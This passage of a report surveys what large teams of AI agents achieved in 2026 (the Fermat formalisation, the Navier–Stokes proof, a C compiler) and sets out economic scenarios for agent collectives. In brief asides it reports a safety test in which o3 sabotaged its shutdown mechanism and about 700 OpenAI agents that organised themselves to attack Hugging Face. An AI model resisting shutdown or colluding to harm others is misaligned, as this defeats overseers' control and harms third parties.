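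Better models probably wouldn't solve this problem, because the agents were already good at working together. A leader or a shared list of priorities could even help the sellers keep prices high.

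## What have teams of hundreds or thousands of agents achieved?

Most of the teams described so far had fewer than a hundred agents, and most of their tasks were tests. In 2026, AI companies also put much larger teams to work on problems that mattered to people outside the lab. The best-documented case is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and the agents had to write a version that a computer could check.

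### What formalising a proof involves

Mathematicians formalise a proof by rewriting it in a programming language such as Lean, whose checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones and ultimately from a few axioms. Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem skips steps that experts find obvious and relies on centuries of earlier work. A formal version must include both the skipped steps and the earlier work, and Mathlib, the main library of formalised mathematics, covered only part of this.

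The checker doesn't verify that a statement means what its author intended. If someone mistakenly defines "prime" so that no number qualifies, Lean will accept a proof that all primes are even, because there are no primes to contradict it. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the mathematics they were supposed to express.

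Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a human project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024. He has a five-year grant of £1 million, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* (2026). For the grant, Buzzard promised to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s, not to complete the proof. The project assumes those results for now. By August 2026 it had a detailed plan and an unfinished library of code, written for people to read and reuse. By then, the theorem was the only one on a well-known list of 100 that hadn't been formalised, according to *FLT* (2026) on Buzzard's blog Xena.

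### Eleven days with a shared plan

Anthropic completed a full formal proof in eleven days that August and published it in September. Dozens of agents running an internal model about as capable as Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the proof.

The first attempts failed. After some early progress, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform designed by the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng and collaborators at Columbia University. On Prove2Me, each theorem has its own card, with a fixed statement, a description in ordinary language and any proofs that agents have submitted. An agent that can't prove statement P directly can instead prove that P follows from two simpler statements, Q and R. Other agents can then work on Q and R at the same time, and once both have proofs, the platform marks P as proved. The links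 between cards form a graph where every agent can see which statements are still open.

Chen, Lu and colleagues explain why sharing ordinary files is harder for agents. When an agent changes one Lean file, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, and agents who edit the same file interfere with one another. An earlier team of agents formalised a 500-page combinatorics textbook in about a week, but large teams of this kind pass every change through a single queue, which becomes the bottleneck. On Prove2Me, an agent that wants to use Q needs only its statement, so someone else can rewrite the proof without disrupting anyone's work.

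One weakness of this arrangement is that an agent can post a false statement, which nobody will ever prove, and any work that relies on it is wasted. The agents therefore usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a lemma that one reviewer approved on the last day. Another agent then worked out a case that the reviewer had only argued about, and found a counterexample. On the ninth day, agents corrected a false statement and proved the whole branch that depended on it within three hours of finding the error.

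Their estimates were much worse than their reviews. They expected one step to take weeks, but an agent finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes, mainly because a proof it had written a few days earlier already contained the hard part.

People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and made occasional comments on priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". They wrote none of the mathematics during the run. But the agents built on Mathlib, followed a route that three mathematicians set out in 1995, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and another human project.

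### Is the proof right, and is it any good?

Prove2Me checks each card separately, assuming the statements below it are true. This would allow circular reasoning, such as proving Q from R and R from Q. So Anthropic recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single Lean project, which took almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. One outside tool confirmed that the final statement matched a reference version and used only Lean's three standard axioms. Another, which reimplements Lean's checker in a different programming language, accepted every part of the proof.

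A second checker is useful because Lean can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that let a bogus proof of the theorem pass. Buzzard looked for signs that the agents had exploited such a bug. He inspected the roughly 100 lines that were neither definitions nor proofs and found only a harmless shortcut, and he considers a hack extremely unlikely. The fixed final statement also protects against bad definitions. An intermediate definition might be too narrow for general use, but it can't change the meaning of the final statement, which is about whole numbers.

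The code works as a machine-checked proof but is much less useful to people. It runs to 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files duplicate a statement in another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Moving the project to a newer version of Lean meant repairing 5,672 proof files individually. By Claude's own assessment, the proof is unreadable as mathematics and its versions of the deep theorems are too restricted to cite as the general results. Buzzard says the work "adds nothing" to the mathematics, but he expects mathematicians to start formalising new research as they produce it.

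Judged by results, the team did something that no human group had done, though Buzzard's group was aiming at a different kind of library. Its speed is more impressive than its size. The run used about six billion output tokens, which would take a single agent writing 100 tokens a second almost two years. The agents coordinated tightly on statements, which they shared almost perfectly, but loosely on proofs. They shared so little of the insides of their proofs that many of them wrote the same lemmas.

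The Next Web estimates the cost at $300,000, based on the public price of Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic probably paid less, since it used its own model. Smaller groups can also use the platform. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

### The same theorem with a thousand agents

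In November, Zhang, Peng and colleagues had a much larger team reproduce the proof, without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering the work.

| | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Model | Similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
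| Shared record | Graph of statements | Database and code repository |
| Starting material | The goal, Mathlib and human projects | 60 statements, their definitions, 47 proved lemmas and a one-sentence route |

The lead was told to split up the problem and assign the parts to helpers. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. Databases of this kind can process simultaneous changes safely, so if two helpers try to claim the same lemma at once, the database can accept one claim and reject the other. After finishing a proof, a helper checked it in Lean and submitted it to the shared code, where a grading program checked it again.

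When all the agents ran on one machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Zhang, Peng and colleagues solved this by giving each agent its own small virtual machine.

The November team was about nine times as fast as the August team, but it had at least ten times as many agents. Its agents wrote about 19 tokens per second each on average, compared with over 60 in August, assuming that "dozens" means fewer than a hundred. Many of the thousand agents may therefore have spent much of their time waiting for Lean to check something or for work to do.

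The comparison is also unfair to the August team, which had to find the intermediate statements and definitions that the November team received at the start. Choosing these is a large part of the planning, because a bad choice can make a later step far harder or impossible. The November team also had a stronger model. The run therefore shows that a thousand agents can stay coordinated on a difficult project for more than a day using ordinary tools, but not how much of the gain in speed came from the number of agents. Similarly, the proof may be shorter because of better sharing, a better model or a better outline.

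### Ten thousand agents on an open problem

Formalisation starts from a proof that people already understand, but a larger team at OpenAI worked on a problem that nobody had solved. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, by developing a singularity, where speeds grow without limit in a finite time.

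About 10,000 agents worked on the proof, using an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra. MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem After 88 Hours* (2026) reports that they explored different approaches, shared intermediate findings and combined the promising ideas. According to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents reached the proof after about 88 hours, having sent 2.7 million messages and used about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalise the proof in Lean and verify it.

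If all 10,000 agents were active throughout, each sent about 270 messages, or one every 20 minutes. The team produced about 48,000 tokens for every message, so most of its reasoning and writing never reached other agents as messages. That looks more like a research field whose members read one another's notes than like a small team in constant conversation.

This is the year's strongest case for a very large team in terms of speed and results. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would need about 41 years to produce 130 billion tokens. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents also used about 170 billion tokens on other problems that OpenAI set them at the same time.

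It is harder to say how much credit the team of agents deserves for the discovery. OpenAI began the effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on the proof after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related problem. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied the allegations. If the agents started with a hint about the method, they had far fewer approaches to explore, though carrying out the proof would still be a major result. We also can't tell from the figures how much coordination contributed, as opposed to a stronger model and a huge budget.

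A famous problem doesn't always need a team organised like this one. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

### A compiler that builds Linux

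The teams that have built large programs are smaller. In early 2026, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. *Parallel Claude Agents Build Linux-Compiling C Compiler* describes how each agent took a copy of the shared code and claimed a task by creating a small file named after it, so that the others would leave it alone. The agent then did the work, merged in the others' changes, uploaded the result and deleted the file. Nobody assigned roles, but some agents came to specialise in fixing bugs and others in removing duplicate code or improving performance.

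After about 2,000 sessions and $20,000, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, listed its defects. The compiler relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one early step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The programs it produced were slower than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

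Carlini also reported that having 16 agents stopped helping once they had to compile Linux. Earlier, each agent could work on a different failing test. But Linux is one enormous program, so all the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then had GCC compile most of Linux's files and the new compiler only a random selection. If the result failed, the fault had to be in that selection, and the same 16 agents could look for different bugs.

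### A million agents without a task

Large groups of agents achieve little when they have nothing to do together. Moltbook, a social network similar to Reddit, opened in January 2026 for AI agents to post on while people watched. It soon listed about 1.5 million agents, but the security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people owned them, and the site had no reliable way to tell whether an agent or a person had written a post. Ming Li and colleagues studied the site in 2026 and found that agents barely adapted to those they interacted with. No agent gained lasting influence, and the population didn't move towards a consensus. The researchers attributed this to the lack of a shared social memory.

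Moltbook has far more agents than the team that solved Navier–Stokes, but they are much less tightly coordinated. This suggests that putting many agents in contact isn't enough to make them a team. It isn't evidence that Moltbook's agents couldn't have solved a problem together, since nobody gave them one.

Agents can also form teams when they aren't supposed to. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately organised themselves, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

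### Why does checkable work suit large teams?

A large team makes many mistakes. If each of the 29,511 theorems in the Fermat proof had an independent 99.99% chance of being correct, and nobody checked them, the chance that all of them were correct would be only about 5%. Because Lean rejects wrong proofs, an agent can fail a hundred times on a lemma without weakening the final result. Once Lean accepts a proof, other agents can use the lemma without knowing how reliable the agent that proved it is, which removes much of the need for trust and reputation.

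A checker also lets a team benefit from rare successes. If one attempt at a lemma has a 1% chance of working, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one valid proof, and Lean can identify it. Without a checker, the team would have to recognise one good answer among hundreds of bad ones, and a vote would probably select a bad one. Copies of one model tend to fail in similar ways, so the real benefit is smaller than in this calculation.

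Formal statements also reduce communication. An agent using a lemma only has to read its Lean statement, which contains everything needed to use the result and may be a few lines long even if the proof takes thousands. ScaleMAS also reduces reading, by limiting how much each search returns, but its messages are summaries that may leave out something important.

Even with a perfect checker, Amdahl's law still applies, because a theorem that depends on a long chain of others can't be finished before they are. Most work also has a weaker checker than Lean. A test suite tries a program on a limited number of cases, so the compiler could pass its tests and still contain bugs. In the search for security flaws described earlier, another agent had to judge which findings were valid. Anthropic's game-building teams could test whether their games ran, but had no comparable test of whether anyone would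 enjoy them.

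## What might very large collectives of agents become?

OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for about four days. Several writers have described what might happen if collectives of millions or billions of agents ran continuously and did much of the world's work. Nobody has seen such a collective, so these scenarios rest on reasoning from economics, evolution and the ease of copying software. They differ most over whether the collective would act like a single agent or like a market.

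### Superorganisms

The oldest scenario concerns emulations, programs that would reproduce a person's brain closely enough to do their job. Nobody has built one. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members accept being deleted for the group's benefit.

Part of the advantage is economic. People work much better at some times than at others, so an employer could save an emulation at its most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks of less than an hour. A group could also teach a million copies in different ways, keep the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Emulations that wanted to survive would refuse to take part. If wages fell until they barely covered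 the cost of computing, even a modest advantage would let groups whose members accepted deletion outbid everyone else for computers.

Deletion would also keep members loyal. A group could test one saved copy exhaustively and then use it to staff an entire army or police force. Each copy would work only briefly, and a fresh one would replace it before experience could change its values. Two countries that distrusted each other could enforce a treaty in a similar way, by sending joint inspection teams and regularly resetting them so they couldn't pass on secrets. Shulman thought such agreements could eventually join many superorganisms into a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world with one decision-making authority at the top. A singleton could prevent a ruinous race between superorganisms or impose a permanent dictatorship.

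Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Suppose a first strike would destroy an enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. People who wanted to live would hold back, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies.

Developers already do something similar to deleting emulations, since they often end an agent instance when its task is done. But they can't assume that agents will always accept this. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites a safety test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down.

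Robin Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, starts by observing that teams and firms share values far more than nations do. Members of a large group adapt to different circumstances, and repeatedly checking whether their values have changed may take a lot of resources. Resetting everyone to one template also discards what they have learned. If one copy has spent years on tax law and another on surgery, there may be no easy way to combine what they know, and the template that does best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would achieve most of the gains with fewer resources. For instance, an emulation could agree before its creation to stop running when it can no longer earn enough to cover its running costs.

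Language-model agents can easily start with a shared goal, because a developer can give every instance the same instructions. Hanson's objection is stronger for agents with long memories, which have more time to drift and would lose more if they were reset. Shared goals also don't guarantee coordination, as Anthropic's game-building agents showed.

### Clans of copies

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, worked out what an economy of emulations might look like under ordinary competition. All the copies of one person form a clan, and the 1,000 most productive clans earn most of the wages. Most of the work is done by short-lived copies that start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire by its close. This cuts costs by a factor of two or three but gives the copies no chance to learn from the job. Employers usually copy whole teams, whose members start together and often end together.

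Members of a clan trust one another more than identical twins do today, so clans borrow money, negotiate over wages and accept legal liability as units. Firms are larger and better managed than today's, but members of one clan may work for many firms and favour one another over their employers. Hanson expects firms to need strong rules against nepotism, and thinks shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of firms and cities. Copying therefore creates strong loyalties without creating a single agent, because clans and firms are different groups.

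### The fully automated firm

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) applies similar ideas to the descendants of language models. He imagines companies in which every worker and manager is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do basically anything a person can. Patel developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and was "25% sure" that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

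The first advantage is that AI workers can be copied. A company could give one AI engineer decades' worth of expertise and then run a million copies, spreading the cost of training across them. It could put copies of a successful team on a thousand projects at once. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and have them review every change to its code. Patel argues that these AI employees would have no private aims to pursue against the company's interests.

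The company could also merge its workers' experience. A central AI would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learned, through summaries, shared internal states or direct changes to its weights. This AI might learn from everything its copies had seen, whereas human chief executives see only filtered reports. Patel suggests that spending $100 billion a year on computing for this role could be worthwhile. A successful company could then copy itself, which human companies can't do because they depend on particular people.

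Developers can already copy agents easily, but merging the agents' experience is much harder. Methods for passing internal states between agents have worked mainly with small models on familiar tasks, and averaging weights works only under limited conditions. Patel predicts almost no miscommunication, but teams of agents are still far from achieving that.

### Would cheaper coordination make firms larger?

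Patel infers from the work of the economist Ronald Coase that firms will probably become much larger. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) argued that firms exist, even though markets can coordinate production through prices, because using a market is costly. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase. An employer can avoid much of this with a single contract in which the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

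Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. As a firm grows, each extra transaction may cost more to organise, and managers may make more mistakes about where to use people and materials. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction itself costs as much as carrying it out on the market or having another firm organise it.

The size of a firm thus depends on the cost of coordinating work internally and the cost of using the market, and AI agents could reduce both. Suppose a company can coordinate a legal review in-house for $100, while finding and contracting an outside firm would cost $120, so it does the work itself. If agents cut the first cost to $20 and the second to $10, the company will hire the outside firm, even though coordinating the review in-house now costs a fifth as much. Coase made the same point about the telephone, which would make firms smaller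 if it reduced the cost of using markets by more than the cost of organising work internally. According to Blockworks, the paper *The Coasean Singularity* argues that AI agents will move much of firms' work into markets, since agents can decide prices and contract terms.

Patel's conclusion therefore requires a reason why AI would help firms more than markets, and Hadfield and Koh offer one. Human nature seems to limit how large firms can grow, since people communicate slowly, know more than they can explain and often dislike work. AI copies inside a firm could exchange information almost instantly and would have no reason to shirk. A firm could also train all its agents on records of their work, so the largest firm might improve fastest. Agents of rival firms would still have secrets to keep from one another, so some of these gains would not extend to dealings between firms.

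Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, built a model of the question. They separate competence, which is skill at the work itself, from coordination, which is how well agents work together. In their illustrative example, a firm with m workers has

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

where L is the firm's competence and c is its members' average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. When c is below 1, the last term is the growing burden of working with more colleagues. Output per worker is highest when

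m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1.

| Coordination (c) | Best size of firm |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 |
| 0.97 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 |
| Above 1 | No limit |

In the example, most human workers have a coordination of 0.75. The formula for the best firm size doesn't include competence, so an AI that is twice as good at its work produces twice as much in firms of the same size. Firms might even shrink at first, as one manager with agents does more. But above a coordination of 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker. One giant firm can then take over a market if customers want enough of what it makes. In small markets, several firms can survive, and some may employ only people.

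This supports Patel's inference only if AI crosses the threshold and demand is large. Imas and colleagues describe the formula as somewhat ad hoc and stress that their scenarios aren't forecasts. The model also leaves out any fall in the cost of trading between firms, the effect behind Coase's telephone example. The advantage of size could also be modest. At a coordination value of 1.04, a firm of a million agents would produce only about a third more per agent than a firm of a thousand, so a smaller firm with better data might survive.

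Whether AI will cross the threshold is an open question, and Imas and colleagues think today's agents still coordinate poorly. They cite a September 2026 interview in which the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents, rather than to single agents' ability to work on long tasks.

The answer may also differ between industries. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that AI could make much larger hierarchies possible, but that large firms have more old systems to rewrite whenever knowledge in their field changes. Outside specialists can spread the cost of keeping up over many clients. The more slowly knowledge changes in an industry, the more that industry would favor large firms over small ones.

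### Markets and patchworks

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a vast economy of agents to emerge without anyone designing it, unless people choose otherwise. In one of their examples, two people's assistants want to book the same holiday accommodation. One gives way and receives payment in a currency for agents, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more. If an agent answers a question with help from a second agent, which relied on a third, each could also be paid according to how useful its contribution was. Agents with good records could charge more, which would reward reliability and specialisation.

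Such an economy could also be unfair or unstable. People with more capable assistants would tend to get better deals, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each user's agents the same budget to bid for shared resources. They also want barriers that stop a crisis among agents from spreading to the human economy. In the 2010 "flash crash", which automated trading probably made worse, about $1 trillion disappeared in 15 minutes, according to Hadfield and Koh.

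*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that is generally intelligent even though no single agent in it is. Each agent could pass work to whichever agent had the best skills or tools for it, much as teams already divide up financial analysis. With enough specialists, the network could do any task that people routinely do. Companies would have a reason to build it piece by piece, because the best general model costs too much to use for everything and a cheap specialist is often good enough.

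The model by Imas and colleagues shows how much complementary skills can matter. It defines a firm's competence as the harmonic mean of its average skills, which the weaker skill pulls down. Suppose coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm of coders has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. An even mixture of coders and writers averages 5 for each skill, so its competence is 5. A firm made up of copies of one AI model gains nothing in this way, because adding another copy leaves the averages unchanged.

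A patchwork of agents could suddenly gain general ability if someone introduced an orchestrator much better at matching tasks to agents. People might not notice at first, since no single system would pass a test of general ability. Tomašev and colleagues also consider the possibility that people would do narrow jobs within the network while agents set the objectives. The network might remain a market, or parts of it might become group agents. Like corporations, group agents can have aims that differ from their members' aims.

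Events since 2025 have weakened the case that a patchwork will come first. Tomašev and colleagues based that case partly on gaps in individual models' abilities, such as their trouble with software tasks that would take a person more than three hours. But the teams behind the Fermat and Navier–Stokes proofs consisted mainly of copies of one strong model, not different specialists. The argument from cost still holds, since many tasks don't need the strongest model.

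### Societies of people and agents

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect people to remain part of the collective. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and law, rather than from better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe could help run an economy by keeping grain accounts without understanding that economy. The next leap, in their view, will come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. An agent with a hard problem could split into a group to debate it, and its members could form further groups that would dissolve once they had an answer.

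Evans and colleagues would rely on institutions to keep order. A court can function no matter who its members are, because judges, lawyers and juries have well-defined roles. Agents could fill similar roles, and different bodies could use AI systems to check one another. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.

Their evidence from AI is that reasoning models trained only to reach correct answers start to generate debates between several points of view, and that encouraging these debates makes the models more accurate. This suggests that debate is useful, but because one model produces all the voices, the finding is equally consistent with a future of single powerful minds.

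In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a blog post about Evans and colleagues' ideas, the scientist Petter Holme objects to the comparison with human groups. Groups can be collectively stupid as well as intelligent, and science has had diminishing returns, which Holme takes as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale well. Collective intelligence and stupidity may roughly cancel out at today's level of knowledge, and agents that learned from that knowledge would then get stuck where people are stuck. Holme says only that nobody knows whether this is true, and would prefer not to argue from human society at all. Holme also warns against trusting promises from people with vested interests. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas all have positions at Google.

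One reply is that an extra scientist may add less than the one before but still add something. In mathematics, at least, agents have also gone beyond human knowledge, as the Navier–Stokes proof shows, but those agents had a checker that could reject their mistakes. Holme's worry has more support where no such checker exists, since groups of agents have followed wrong majorities and ignored facts that only one member knew. Researchers can avoid relying on the analogy by measuring how agents' results on each kind of task change as their groups grow.

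### What could hold a large collective back?

Even a well-coordinated collective needs some way to tell whether its plans are working, a point Patel takes from the writer Gwern Branwen. Companies can tell from their profits and losses, which come from outside the company and are hard to dispute. A firm that made everything for itself would lose much of this information. If it neither bought nor sold steel, it couldn't compare its costs with a competitor's, and might waste steel for years without noticing. Patel therefore doesn't think one firm will inevitably take over the economy.

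Knowledge is also hard to gather in one place. Suppose a million copies each write 100 tokens a second. A central AI that could read 100,000 tokens a second would see only one token in a thousand, so it would have to rely on summaries, as chief executives do now. The company could add more instances at the centre, but they would have to coordinate with one another. Other knowledge lies outside the company, such as what large numbers of people want. Tomašev and colleagues point out that finding this out can easily overwhelm any single coordinator, which is a reason to use prices.

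When workers are easy to copy, other things limit what they can do. Experiments need materials and energy, and some need volunteers. A robot can be in only one place at a time, and other organisations may own the data or instruments that an agent needs. If a medical trial has to follow patients for three years, a million extra researchers can't speed up the results. The copies also need computing power, which Patel expects to replace talent as the main limit on a firm's workforce.

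Patel thinks copying removes the conflict between such a firm and its workers but sharpens the one between the AIs and the shareholders, who would know as little as they do now. Hadfield and Koh add that developers can't be sure what a trained AI is trying to achieve. A million copies with the same slightly wrong goal could work together very well and still fail the firm's owners. Other agents could audit them, but auditors that run the same model may make the same mistakes.

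### How the scenarios differ

| Scenario | Who holds the goals? | What keeps members in line? | One agent or a market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman's superorganism | The group as a whole | Loyalty tests, and deletion before values drift | One agent, which may join others in a singleton |
| Hanson's clans | Individual emulations and their clans | Contracts, reputation and trust within clans | A market of firms and clans |
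| Patel's automated firm | A central AI, on behalf of shareholders | Shared origin and constant supervision by copies | One agent that competes in a market |
| Tomašev and colleagues' patchwork | Many users and companies, or possibly the network itself | Prices, reputation and deposits that agents lose if they misbehave | A market that may contain group agents |
| Evans and colleagues' society | People and agents in many different roles | Institutions that check one another | Neither, since institutions coordinate much of the activity |

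The scenarios could also overlap. An economy of agents might contain several automated firms, and one of them might reset its workers the way a superorganism would.

### What would tell them apart?

The most useful measurement would be output per agent as a group grows, with the same model and budget for each agent. If output per agent kept rising as groups grew to thousands of agents on ordinary commercial work, very large firms would become much more likely. The size of companies is a less reliable sign, because a company might grow by owning scarce computers. It would also help to know what share of agent work companies buy from others rather than do in-house. An increase in that share would support *The Coasean Singularity* over Patel.

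Researchers could test Shulman's account against Hanson's by watching what operators do with agents that have worked for months. Regular resets to a tested state would fit Shulman's account, particularly if companies that reset their agents outcompeted those that didn't. If operators let agents keep their experience, researchers would need to check whether copies in different departments still put the shared goal first.

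To detect a patchwork AGI, Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. A network would qualify if it routinely solved a wide range of problems that none of its members could solve alone. A fair test would give the best single member the whole group's budget. The society that Evans and colleagues describe depends more on who has authority. It would look less likely if people stopped setting objectives, or if AI auditors rarely found anything the audited company had to change.

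So far, Imas and colleagues see leaner start-ups, flatter management and steady or rising demand for experienced managers, but no large change in employment or market structure. Their model predicts roughly this pattern when AI becomes more competent without becoming much better at coordination. Slow adoption by companies could also produce it.
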